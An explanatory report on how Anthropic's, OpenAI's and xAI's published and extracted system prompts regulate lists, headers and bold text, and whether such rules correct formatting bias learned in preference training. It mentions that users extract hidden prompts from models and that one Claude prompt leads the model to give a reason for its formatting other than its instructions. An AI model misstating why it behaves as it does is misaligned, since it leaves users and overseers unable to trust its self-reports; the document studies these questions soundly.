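# System prompt rules against lists, headers and bold text as evidence of formatting bias

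## What are formatting rules in a system prompt, and what could they reveal?

Companies that run AI assistants give them standing written instructions, some of which cover how answers look on the screen. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, publishes its instructions on a page called *System Prompts*. Under a rule there from April 2026, Claude "avoids over-formatting responses" with devices such as bold type, headers and bulleted lists. Claude may still use a list when the user wants one, or when an answer has so many parts that only a list will express it clearly.

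Research finds that people and automated graders often favour the more heavily formatted of two answers. If training on such comparisons taught models to overuse bullet points, a system prompt rule against them may be a correction. The rule may also be an ordinary style preference, like those in a publisher's style guide. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the model receives its instructions and how it is trained.

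### System prompts and Markdown

A system prompt is text that an assistant's operator places before the conversation to instruct the model. Users of a chat app normally don't see it. A language model writes by continuing the text it is given, which includes both the system prompt and the user's question, so both affect the answer in the same way.

Anthropic uses the system prompt in its web and mobile apps to supply facts, such as the current date, and to encourage certain behaviour. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, the programming interface through which developers build their own products on the model. Those developers can write their own system prompt or use none. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, and it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. The app's prompt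 includes the exact model name. The API therefore lets outsiders examine a model without the instructions Anthropic gives it in the apps.

Published prompts are also incomplete. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described the tool in detail and attributed the details to additional instructions that the app adds for features such as search, memory and file creation. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence by itself, but leaked copies had already shown unpublished tool instructions in 2025. A model may therefore have received a formatting rule even if its published prompt contains none.

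The formatting is usually Markdown, a set of plain-text marks that chat interfaces display as visual structure. A line that begins with # becomes a header, two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold, and a hyphen or a number at the start of a line makes a list item. If a program does not convert the marks, the reader sees the raw characters. The model generates these marks along with its words, so training can make a bullet point more or less likely, just as it can for a word.

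Only some formatting rules restrict formatting. Anthropic cites always putting code in Markdown as an example of what its prompt encourages. The Claude 4 prompt that Willison annotated included a rule about how to write lists well, which set a minimum length of one or two sentences for each bullet point.

### How preference training works

A model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. One way developers improve it is preference training, which trains it towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer.

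The developer collects two answers to the same prompt and has a rater choose between them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each record as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and warns against treating the choice as ground truth. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident tone in an answer that is wrong. The choice can also be made without a human. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists AI feedback and automatic checks of a task, along with expert raters, among the possible sources.

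The developer then trains a reward model on these records. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is usually a language model with a small added layer, so that it puts out a single number for an answer instead of more text. The link between the numbers and the choices is a formula from Bradley and Terry (1952), which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, gives in two equivalent forms. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ as the scores of answers A and B:

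$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the difference counts and a score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

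Suppose two answers contain the same sentences, one as a paragraph and one as bullets, and raters pick the bullets 60 times out of 100. The score difference that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. Over many such pairs, the reward model learns to add roughly that much for bullets. It has no record of the raters' reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the rater was using.

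In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can amplify a mild preference. If the bulleted answer scores 0.41 higher, a model trained only to maximize this score would end up using bullets every time, even though 40 in 100 raters preferred the paragraph. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which partly limits this effect. The score is also usually the same for every reader. In the standard set-up that *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, and the finished model reflects the preferences of a population, so someone who dislikes bullets still gets the format the majority liked.

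### Formatting bias and a taste for readable answers

Formatting bias is a preference for formatted answers that goes beyond any gain in clarity or usefulness to the reader. The term applies to human voters, reward models and AI judges (language models that a developer uses to compare or grade answers). A rater who prefers bullets only because they make an answer easier to use is not showing formatting bias.

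In a bread recipe, numbers show the order of the steps and help the cook find the next one after turning away to work the dough. A rater who prefers the numbered version to the same words in one block therefore has a good reason. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) also permits lists on request, or where the content has enough parts that a list makes it clearer.

Suppose a user has just lost her father, and the assistant replies with four bullets under a bold heading. The condolences have no order to preserve, she won't be scanning them for a particular item, and the layout may well do harm. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model to leave formatting out of friendly, personal or emotional chats, on the grounds that it makes a conversation sound formal and professional. A rater or reward model that still scores the bulleted condolences higher than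 the same words in plain sentences has a formatting bias.

Under the formula, the difference of 0.41 is the sum of a part justified by how much the formatting helps the reader and a remainder, which is the bias. The bias may be zero for the recipe, and it is at least 0.41 for the condolences. Most answers fall somewhere between. If the question is why bread rises, a reader in a hurry can skim a list, but a reader who wants the reasoning needs the "because" and "unless" that lists tend to leave out.

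Researchers have used working definitions of bias that are easier to measure than usefulness to the reader. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compares how often a pattern such as bold text or a list occurs in preferred and rejected answers, and treats a significant difference as a potential bias. That definition would also count a sensible preference for numbered recipes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measures how far a preference model departs from the majority of three human judgments on each example, with structure as one of five features. A reward model could overrate bulleted condolences and still pass this test if people overrated them equally. Measuring usefulness would require evidence other than these preferences, such as whether people find a fact faster or remember an argument better. Without it, preference studies are limited as an explanation for a formatting rule, because a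 measured preference for lists may be partly or wholly deserved.

### Two readings of a rule

One reading of "avoid over-formatting" is that the rule counters a trained habit, something the model does without being instructed to because of how its developer trained it. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something very foolish. He thinks a prompt can often be read as a list of what the model did before its developer told it to stop, and he takes an instruction against lists in small talk as a hint that language models are strongly inclined to use lists.

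The other reading is that these rules are house style, a company's choice of how its product should write, regardless of what the model would do by default. A newspaper can tell its reporters to spell out numbers below ten without thinking they overuse numerals. Anthropic's remark about the tone of emotional chats fits this reading. So does a rule in the same Anthropic prompt against bullet points when Claude declines a task, because the extra care makes the refusal easier to take. Both reasons would apply even to a model that didn't overuse bullet points.

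Willison's later reporting shows the limits of the warning-sign comparison. The Fable 5.1 prompt gained a long passage against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The model may well have been reproducing lyrics, but the lawsuit would explain the timing better than any change in the model. Deleting a rule also doesn't necessarily mean that the model has overcome the weakness it addressed. With Claude 4, Anthropic dropped one instruction about counting letters and another about altered versions of famous riddles. When Willison tried both tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, it counted the letters correctly but still fell for the riddle.

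The same formatting rule can reflect both the model's habits and the company's product decisions. Breunig (2026) compares two successive Claude prompts in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, and treats the model's quirks and the product's design as two changing things that a prompt has to keep up with. A rule is useful where the model's unprompted behaviour differs from what the company wants. That difference can arise because the model changed, or because the company changed its mind about what a good answer looks like. Some rules may change nothing, and remain as a precaution or because nobody got round to deleting them.

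### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who infer a flaw in training from a formatting rule are usually claiming that the model over-formats without the rule, that preference training caused the over-formatting, and that the developer wrote the rule to correct it. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

The most direct way to test whether a model over-formats without a rule is to put the same questions to it through the API, with and without the rule, and count the headers, list items and bold phrases. To call the formatting excessive, someone must also judge what the content and the reader needed. Developers' own accounts are evidence too. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states that the company's earlier models overused bullets and bold in chat and that Fable 5.1 leans the other way. Anthropic is in a good position to know, though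 the guide gives no figures. Counting formatting marks can also miss lists written without bullets. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 pack curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs, and he partly blames the rule.

Preference training is only one possible cause of heavy formatting. Much of the text models first learn from comes from the web, where software documentation and forum posts are full of Markdown. Developers also train models to imitate sample answers, whose writers may have liked lists. To test whether preference training is a cause, researchers can compare one model before and after it, or change the share of formatted answers among the preferred ones while keeping everything else fixed. Studies of voters and reward models can show that their choices favor formatting, and so that training on those choices would push a model the same way. How strongly it affected a particular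 commercial model depends on data and settings that companies mostly keep private.

Evidence of why a developer wrote the rule includes what the developer has said, any reason given in the rule itself, and whether the wording changed when the model's behaviour did. The Anthropic guide says that many prompts contain anti-formatting rules written to reduce the overuse of formatting, and it advises developers to remove or replace them for Fable 5.1. This makes it more likely that Anthropic had the same reason for the rules in its own chat prompt. But the guide does not say what caused the overuse. A company can notice that its model writes too many bullet points, and write a rule against them, without knowing which stage of training caused the problem.

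## What have Claude's published prompts said about lists, headers and bold text?

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. The archive is the longest official record of a company's formatting instructions to its assistant. In a little over two years, Anthropic went from no instruction on lists to a ban with a single exception, and then, for some models, to one permissive sentence.

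### From Markdown for code to a ban on lists

The earliest entries are dated 12 July 2024 and cover Claude Opus 3, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3.5, which are Anthropic's large, small and middle-sized models. In all three, the only formatting Anthropic asked for was Markdown for code, which keeps a program's spacing and symbols intact. Anthropic didn't mention headers, bold text or bulleted lists. It did already use the prompt to control other aspects of style, telling Sonnet 3.5 not to open its replies with fillers such as "Certainly!" and "Great!".

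On 22 October 2024, alongside a new version of Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic added a passage on how to type Markdown. Claude was to put one space after a header's hash marks and leave a blank line before and after headers, lists and code blocks. It was to indent a nested bullet by two spaces under another bullet and by three under a numbered item. These indents line the nested bullet up with the text of the item above it, which starts after a hyphen and a space or after "1." and a space. If the indent is too small, Markdown programs display the bullet at the outer level. The passage doesn't limit how often Claude may use headers or lists, and Anthropic evidently expected Claude to use both.

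A month later, the prompt of 22 November 2024 allowed Claude to write a bulleted or numbered list only if "the human explicitly asks" for one. Otherwise Claude was to put the items in a sentence, as in "some things include: x, y, and z". Each bullet point had to be at least one or two sentences long, unless the user wanted otherwise.

The October and November entries give the same model identifier, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, so Anthropic added the ban to a model that had already been in use for a month. In the same revision, Anthropic deleted an instruction to prefer a concise answer and offer to elaborate, and it added no call for shorter answers.

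The November prompt kept the instructions for typing nested bullets, a few paragraphs above the ban. The two were compatible, because a user could still ask for a list and Claude would then need instructions for typing it. The prompt still did not restrict headers or bold text, so an answer with a header over every paragraph and a bold phrase in every sentence would have complied with the November rule, as long as it contained no list.

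The first secure date for the ban is 22 November 2024. An entry for Haiku 3.5 is headed 22 October 2024 and contains both the typing instructions and the ban, in the same words as the November prompt for Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic evidently edited the entry later and left the old heading in place. The entry has one prompt for text-only chats and another for chats with images. The image prompt includes details of Sonnet 3.7, whose identifier carries the date 19 February 2025. The text-only prompt gives a different help address from the one in the Sonnet 3.5 prompts of autumn 2024, and this newer address also appears in Anthropic's prompts from 2026.

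The two Haiku 3.5 prompts also differ on lists. In text-only chats, Claude could not use them unless the user asked. In chats with images, it "avoids writing lists" and limits any list it needs to the key information. The two texts probably come from different months, which may explain why the rule for chats with images is looser.

### How "over-formatting" entered the prompts

The looser wording closely matches the prompt for Sonnet 3.7. That prompt told Claude to avoid lists, to write "a few comma separated items" where those would be enough, and to answer in one to three sentences or a short paragraph if it could. It also asked for the shortest answer possible, so the rule on lists was largely a way to keep answers short at the time.

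Under a separate paragraph of the Sonnet 3.7 prompt, Claude should keep a warm, natural tone and should not use lists when a chat is casual or emotional, or when someone wants advice. The rule is broad because it covers advice. Someone weighing two job offers might like to see the advantages of each in a list, but would have had to ask for one.

The Claude 4 prompt that Willison annotated in May 2025 included the minimum length for bullet points that Anthropic introduced with Sonnet 3.5 and the instruction against lists in small talk from the Sonnet 3.7 prompt.

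By 16 April 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the formatting rules had their own labelled block of about 265 words. It opens with the instruction against "over-formatting", followed by an instruction to use the minimum formatting that makes an answer clear and readable. The November 2024 ban covered only lists, while this block also covers bold emphasis and headers. It omits the earlier instructions on spaces and indents.

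The block also bans bullets, numbered lists and "excessive bolded text" in reports, documents, technical documentation and explanations. The wording of one sentence shows how Anthropic arrived at this rule. Claude should not use lists "for reports, documents, explanations, or unless the person explicitly asks" for one. This is ungrammatical, but it makes sense as the November 2024 ban with three kinds of document inserted in the middle. The passage on reports doesn't mention headers, so a report in unbroken paragraphs under a few headers would have complied, as long as the headers were part of the minimum formatting needed for clarity.

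Parts of the April block can conflict. Its last paragraph allows a list if an answer has many parts and the list is "essential to clearly express the information". Suppose a user asks for an explanation of how to install a printer, which takes nine steps. The ban applies because the answer is an explanation, but the exception may also apply because the reader must follow the steps in order. Anthropic did not state which rule takes precedence.

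Six weeks later, Anthropic cut the block to about 180 words but kept every clause. The new version, dated 28 May 2026, appears in *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). (Anthropic translates the titles and menus of these pages but leaves the prompts in English.) The broken sentence is gone, and the ban on lists in reports now has a clear exception for when a person asks for a list or a ranking. Anthropic also replaced April's hedged wording, "should generally only use", with the statement that Claude "uses lists, bullets, and formatting only when" one of the stated conditions holds.

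### Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 side by side

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model in a new tier above Opus. Its formatting block, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), repeats the Opus 4.8 wording except that it omits the clause saying Claude always respects a request for minimal formatting. The prompt Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 on 1 September is much more permissive.

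| Subject | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Avoid over-formatting and use the minimum needed for clarity | Use the minimum needed for clarity |
| When Claude may use a list | Only if asked, or if lists are "essential for clarity" | If asked, or if lists "help with clarity" |
| Reports, documents, technical documentation, explanations | No bullets, numbered lists or excessive bold, unless the person asks for a list or ranking | No separate rule |
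| Typical conversation and simple questions | Prose unless asked; short replies are fine | Short replies are fine |
| Friendly, personal or emotional chats | No separate rule | No formatting, because it makes the tone formal and professional |
| Declining a task | No bullet points | No bullet points |
| Length of a bullet point | At least one or two sentences, unless the person wants otherwise | No rule |
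| Request for minimal formatting | No clause | Claude always complies |

The largest change is that Fable 5.1's prompt no longer bans lists in reports and explanations, which are much of what people ask an assistant to write. The change from "essential" to "help" may matter as much. Suppose a user wants to compare three phone contracts by price, data allowance and length. A careful paragraph could hold those nine facts, so a list isn't essential, and Fable 5 should have written the paragraph. A list would make the facts easier to compare, so Fable 5.1 may use one.

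Anthropic kept the general standard of minimum formatting but dropped the word "over-formatting". It also kept the rule against bullet points in refusals. It added a rule for personal chats, with a reason that takes up about a quarter of the block. This rule is narrower than the one for Sonnet 3.7 because it no longer mentions advice, but wider because it excludes all formatting, not only lists.

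Most of the Fable 5.1 block reuses text from earlier prompts, and only the passage on personal chats has new wording. The opening sentence on lists is identical to one in the July prompt for Opus 5. The promise to respect requests for minimal formatting uses the April wording from Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had shortened for Opus 4.8 and left out of Fable 5. The sentences on minimum formatting and on refusals come from Fable 5, and the first lost its full stop when Anthropic cut the text.

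Other instructions that Anthropic added to the Fable 5.1 prompt could affect layout, though they don't mention it. They tell Claude to keep answers brief and to weigh a full answer against the reader's need to "quickly scan and understand the most important part". Anthropic leaves the method to Claude, which could make an answer easier to scan by using a short list or by giving the conclusion in the first sentence.

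The same prompt contains a sample refusal that seems inconsistent with its rule against bullet points in refusals. A user asks for a drawing of the cover of a well-known picture book, and Claude declines and offers two alternatives as a numbered list. This technically complies with the rule, which covers only bullet points. But if full sentences soften a refusal, as Anthropic suggests, they should soften this one too, and a model may learn as much from a worked example in its prompt as from a general instruction.

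Readers who relied on a summary could easily have missed these changes. Willison keeps a public collection of the prompts and has an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarize each revision because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own instructions. Luna's five-point summary of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 includes copyright, drug guidance and the handling of rude users, but not lists. Breunig's comparison of the two prompts starts with the list rule.

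### Different rules for different models

Anthropic had already dropped the ban for one model, Opus 5, more than five weeks before it released Fable 5.1. The Opus 5 prompt dated 24 July 2026 covers lists and formatting in a single 21-word sentence, which lets Claude use lists and bullet points if asked or if they help with clarity. It has no general call for minimum formatting, no rule for refusals and no clause on requests for less formatting. The sentence is unchanged in the entries of 30 October and 9 November, but by 30 October Anthropic had added a longer passage on phrasing, which tells Claude to write plainly and avoid mannerisms such as asides between dashes and invented labels in scare quotes.

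Opus 4.7's prompt kept the ban on lists in reports and explanations throughout. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has entries for 16 April, 30 October and 9 November 2026, and the two later entries use the condensed wording from Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore rewrote the older model's formatting block after it had relaxed the rule for newer models, but left the ban in. It may have had a reason to keep the ban for that model, or it may have copied the Opus 4.8 text without reconsidering each clause.

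As a result, on 9 November 2026 the published prompt for Opus 4.7 prohibited bullets in reports, while the one for Opus 5 allowed them where they helped. Users can switch models mid-conversation, so the rule could change between one answer and the next. The model can also change without the user choosing it, because Anthropic's safeguards send some queries for the Fable models to Opus 5. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Between late July and the end of August, a Fable 5 user whose query was rerouted would have received an answer from a model without the ban.

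Anthropic has since released newer models. The entries of 9 November list Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 among the current models. Fable 5.2 was not yet on that list on 30 October. Neither the Opus 5 sentence nor the Fable 5.1 block is a safe guide to what Anthropic tells these later models about lists, because the rules for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 differed so much on a single day.

### Kinds of formatting instruction

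Only some of the clauses in these prompts limit how much formatting Claude produces. The typing instructions of October 2024 make sure that the app properly displays any header or list Claude decides to use. The older instruction to use Markdown for code likewise makes sure that code displays properly. A model could follow both and still use headers in every answer or in none.

A ban forbids a kind of formatting in some situation, and anyone can check whether the model obeyed by looking for that formatting in its answer. In November 2024, Claude's prompt banned lists in nearly every answer. By Fable 5.1, only two narrow bans remained, one on bullet points in refusals and one on any formatting in personal chats.

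Anthropic replaced the wider bans mostly with conditions on use. Claude may write a list if the content is "multifaceted enough", and may use as much formatting as clarity needs. Checking whether a model followed such a condition requires judging the content as well as counting bullets, and two sensible readers could disagree about whether an answer with four parts qualifies. A condition also leaves the model more room than a ban does to follow any tendencies it already has.

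Other clauses concern tone. Anthropic asks for natural prose in ordinary conversation and explains that formatting can feel out of place in a personal one. The rule on refusals is worded as a ban but also concerns tone, because Anthropic justifies it by its effect on a disappointed user.

The minimum length for bullet points is harder to classify, because it is guidance on how to write a list well but also indirectly discourages lists. An ingredient or a place name can't fill a sentence without padding, so under this rule Claude would have to put ten ingredients or six place names in a paragraph, unless the person had asked for short bullets.

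Finally, the prompts for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 tell Claude to obey users who ask for less formatting. This is the firmest clause in the block. If a person asks for no lists, Claude should "always" comply, even where the content would otherwise qualify for one. Requests for more formatting appear instead as exceptions to the bans and conditions. The prompts for Fable 5 and Opus 5 lack this clause, but those models didn't necessarily ignore such requests. Both prompts mention a settings page where users can record their formatting preferences, which would serve little purpose if Claude disregarded them.

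### What the archive leaves out

On the archive's index page, Anthropic used to describe the published text as the system prompt of the apps. It now says that, for current models, the pages contain one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Readers can't tell from the archive whether those versions contain the same formatting rules or rules adapted to answers that draw on search results.

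The archive also omits the instructions that the app adds for features such as search and file creation. These instructions could well affect layout, since a report saved as a document needs different formatting from a chat reply. Willison regrets that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. Many people now use those products to write reports and technical documentation, and the published rules on reports may not apply there.

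The dates need care even within the published part. An older copy of the archive said that Anthropic put updates between versions in bold, and some 2024 entries do this. But the November 2024 ban on lists is in ordinary type, so a reader who looked only for bold passages would have missed it. Willison's collection makes it much easier to compare full texts, but he takes its dates from Anthropic's headings, so it would inherit any mistake like the one in the Haiku 3.5 entry.

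Asking Claude about its rules is a poor way to fill these gaps. In the Opus 4.8 prompt, Anthropic told the model not to attribute its behaviour to its system prompt, because users cannot see it and this would confuse them. If a user asks that model why it wrote a report without bullets, it may therefore answer that prose suits the subject, whether or not a formatting rule played a part.

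## Do other companies' prompts ask for less formatting or for more?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has asked its models for both more and less formatting. Until October 2026, its public guidelines made Markdown the default for typed answers and asked for bold text and lists only where they help a reader skim. ChatGPT users can also choose more or fewer headers and lists. None of these is a ban like the one Anthropic gave Claude in November 2024.

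There is less evidence on other products. xAI publishes prompts for its assistant Grok, but the Grok passages discussed below concern tools, politics and safety more than layout. This comparison doesn't cover the formatting rules of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's programming tool Codex, or search assistants such as Perplexity, so we can't use it to tell what the industry as a whole asks for.

### Published, open-source and extracted prompts

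Outsiders learn a prompt's wording when the company publishes it, when it appears in a product's open-source code, or when a user gets the model to repeat it.

A published prompt is good evidence of the wording a company stands behind, but the product may run on a different one. xAI began posting Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" unprompted. At the time, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* counted xAI and Anthropic among the very few major companies with public prompts. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI partly blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *13 posts tagged “xai”* that this line was missing from the history of the published files. So even if those files contain no rule on lists, Grok may still have one. Willison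 later described Anthropic as the only major lab to publish its chat prompts, leaving out xAI, possibly because of such gaps.

xAI's files are also templates with switches in them. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) translates the release of 16 May 2025 into Chinese. In the prompt for Grok 3, the line about searching the web applies only if search is on, and the passage about memory only if memory is on. Two users can therefore get different instructions from the same file.

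Open-source code is better evidence of what a product sends to the model, because anyone can read the program that sends it. Codex is open source, and Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes a line from its April 2026 instructions for GPT-5.5 that forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" unless they are clearly relevant. Someone probably wrote that line because the model had been mentioning goblins. But even in open code, one file may not hold all the instructions. Two days after quoting the goblin rule, Willison described a new Codex feature that adds more prompts at the end of a turn while the model works towards a goal.

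A programming tool's prompt is also poor evidence about the same company's chat app. Google's terminal tool, Gemini CLI, is open source, but its users mostly want code, and the Gemini app may have quite different rules on lists.

Extraction is the weakest of the three, because the model may paraphrase, leave things out or make them up. Two copies of Grok's prompt, both from conversations that users published, show the problem. The *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) dated 23 April opens with "the system prompts and guidelines for Grok 3" and has headings such as "Identity" and "Tools". The *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025) dated 4 May begins "You are Grok 3 built by xAI" and closely matches the official text that xAI released twelve days later. The April copy looks like Grok's own summary, with headings that Grok added. This is a particular problem for research on formatting, since a model that tends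 to write lists can turn its instructions into one.

An extracted prompt can also belong to the wrong model. When a user tried to extract the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison thought the result might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. The chat window also apparently did not show parts of the prompt that xAI had written inside tags, so the user saw an incomplete text.

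Repeating the request in different words catches some of these errors. When OpenAI introduced study mode, a ChatGPT feature for students, in July 2025, Willison tried several ways of extracting its prompt and got the same text each time. Invented text would probably have varied. This check can't detect a passage that the model leaves out every time.

### OpenAI's Model Spec on Markdown

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave in ChatGPT and through the API, is the longest public record of the company's formatting preferences. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, so a formatting rule there, unlike one in a system prompt, can affect every product built on those models. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

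The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, described a planned setting called "interactive". With the setting on, which was the default, the model would use Markdown and a talkative style. With it off, the model would use minimal formatting and give only what was requested, which suits output that a program has to process. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, gave "neat bullet points" as an example of the clear delivery the company hoped for.

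The version of 27 October 2025 has two rules relevant to lists and bold text. In a passage on being clear and direct, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to use formatting "judiciously to aid the user in scanning the response". OpenAI also prefers a direct answer to a list of facts, so a model asked for the capital of France should answer Paris, without a survey of French history and cuisine. The passage calls for some restraint, but it implies that formatting often helps.

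The other rule makes Markdown the format of all output "unless otherwise specified", along with LaTeX, a notation for mathematics. In it, OpenAI mostly explains technical details, such as how to mark equations, label a block of code with its language, and stop a stray dash from turning into a bullet. An ordinary paragraph is already valid Markdown, so a model could follow this rule without ever writing a header. But the rule lists headings, bold text and tables as available features, and a model trained on it may well learn to use them.

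OpenAI put both rules at the lowest of its five levels of authority. A user or developer can override a rule at this level without mentioning it, if the context makes clear what they want. Only an explicit request could override Anthropic's November 2024 ban.

The sample answers in the same version give a better idea of what OpenAI wanted. A user still grieving for his father after a year gets three short paragraphs that suggest a support group, a therapist and a journal, with no bullets. A user who struggles to draw faces gets several exercises, also in paragraphs. But a user who asks for every week between two dates gets a numbered list. In its comments on the first two answers, OpenAI praises their tone and does not mention layout, so the lack of bullets may reflect the taste of whoever wrote the examples.

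### What the October 2026 revision dropped

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) compares the new version with that of 18 August. The August version had a chapter on style, with items on using Markdown and on being concise and conversational in speech. That chapter is no longer among the main headings. OpenAI says in the new introduction that it deliberately leaves many details of style and personality to users' preferences.

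OpenAI kept some defaults that affect the content of an answer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side. OpenAI also added guidance that the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations. A user who asked for fewer bullet points last week should therefore not have to ask again today.

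The removal of the Markdown item is weak evidence that OpenAI had come to see Markdown as a problem. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues more generally that capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the retired "style guidance" included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he does not consider matters of style. OpenAI removed the Markdown item at the same time as those sections. ChatGPT's own system prompt, which OpenAI doesn't publish, may still contain rules on formatting.

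### The "Headers & Lists" setting

OpenAI had already given users some control over formatting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* dates the new settings to 19 December 2025. They cover warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each can be set only to more, default or less, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*.

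OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates the two ends of the scale with tips for a job interview. With more Markdown, the answer is a checklist of five labelled points, such as "Logistics: outfit, route, time, materials". With less, it is three sentences of advice. The checklist contains more details, but the paragraph gives a reason for researching the company, which is to explain why the role fits. OpenAI promises that an answer with less warmth or enthusiasm will be just as long and complete. It makes no such promise for headers and lists, and its example suggests that changing the layout also changes the content.

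Users who choose ChatGPT's option for more formatting are asking for headers, lists and tables "when it helps", not everywhere. OpenAI does not explain how the setting works. The simplest implementation would add a sentence to the model's instructions, in which case some ChatGPT conversations would contain a request for more formatting and others a request for less.

Users can also state a preference in their own words. OpenAI suggests using custom instructions, which apply to every chat, to name the types of output wanted, such as bullets or tables. *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, also from OpenAI, warns that a saved memory can also override the style of the personality a user has chosen. A screenshot of a ChatGPT answer full of bullets is therefore weak evidence about the model's default, unless the person who took it had none of these preferences saved.

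### A correction without a published rule

OpenAI has also reduced its models' use of lists without publishing a rule against them. It promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" from the updated GPT-5.5 Instant in the 28 May 2026 entry of its *Model Release Notes*. When the model launched about three weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

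The May note is the clearest sign that a company other than Anthropic thought its model used too many bullets. The update covered both ChatGPT and the API, so a change to ChatGPT's system prompt alone can't account for it, and OpenAI probably changed the model itself. OpenAI does sometimes adjust style through the system prompt. An entry from January 2026, with "System Prompt Update" in its title, describes a more conversational tone for GPT-5.2 Instant.

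That conclusion isn't certain, because OpenAI can add instructions that the tester can't see to API conversations too. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, and it answered correctly, even when he supplied his own system prompt. OpenAI was evidently sending the date in a hidden prompt.

Tommy Hughes, another user, extracted what appears to be the text of that hidden prompt. The text includes a warning that the model's output "may need to be parsed by code or displayed", and a default wordiness of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the text directly, but when he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity" setting without mentioning a number, it answered about 3 out of 10, so at least this part of the extraction is likely accurate.

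### Voice, terminals and other surfaces

A list that works on a screen can fail in speech. The October 2025 Model Spec has separate guidance for voice conversations, which the model identifies from a system message. In one example, a user asks what to consider for a thirtieth birthday party. OpenAI marks a reply with seven labelled bullets as a violation because it overloads the user with detail. The approved reply names a few considerations in one sentence and offers a detailed list if the user wants it. A listener can't skim or look back at the third item, so this restraint has a practical reason unrelated to the model's habits.

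Spoken answers can be long if the question calls for it. When a user asks for a detailed account of the causes of the First World War, the approved reply runs to several paragraphs. It introduces the first cause with "Nationalism is a good place to start", which guides a listener as a header would guide a reader.

Whether a terminal, the text-only window in which programmers type commands, also calls for plain text depends on the software. xAI released the code of Grok Build, its terminal tool for programmers, in July 2026. Willison found a component in it that draws flowcharts with ordinary text characters, so the model can send a diagram and the program can display it. A formatting rule for such a tool may reflect which marks the software can convert more than how much structure the reader wants.

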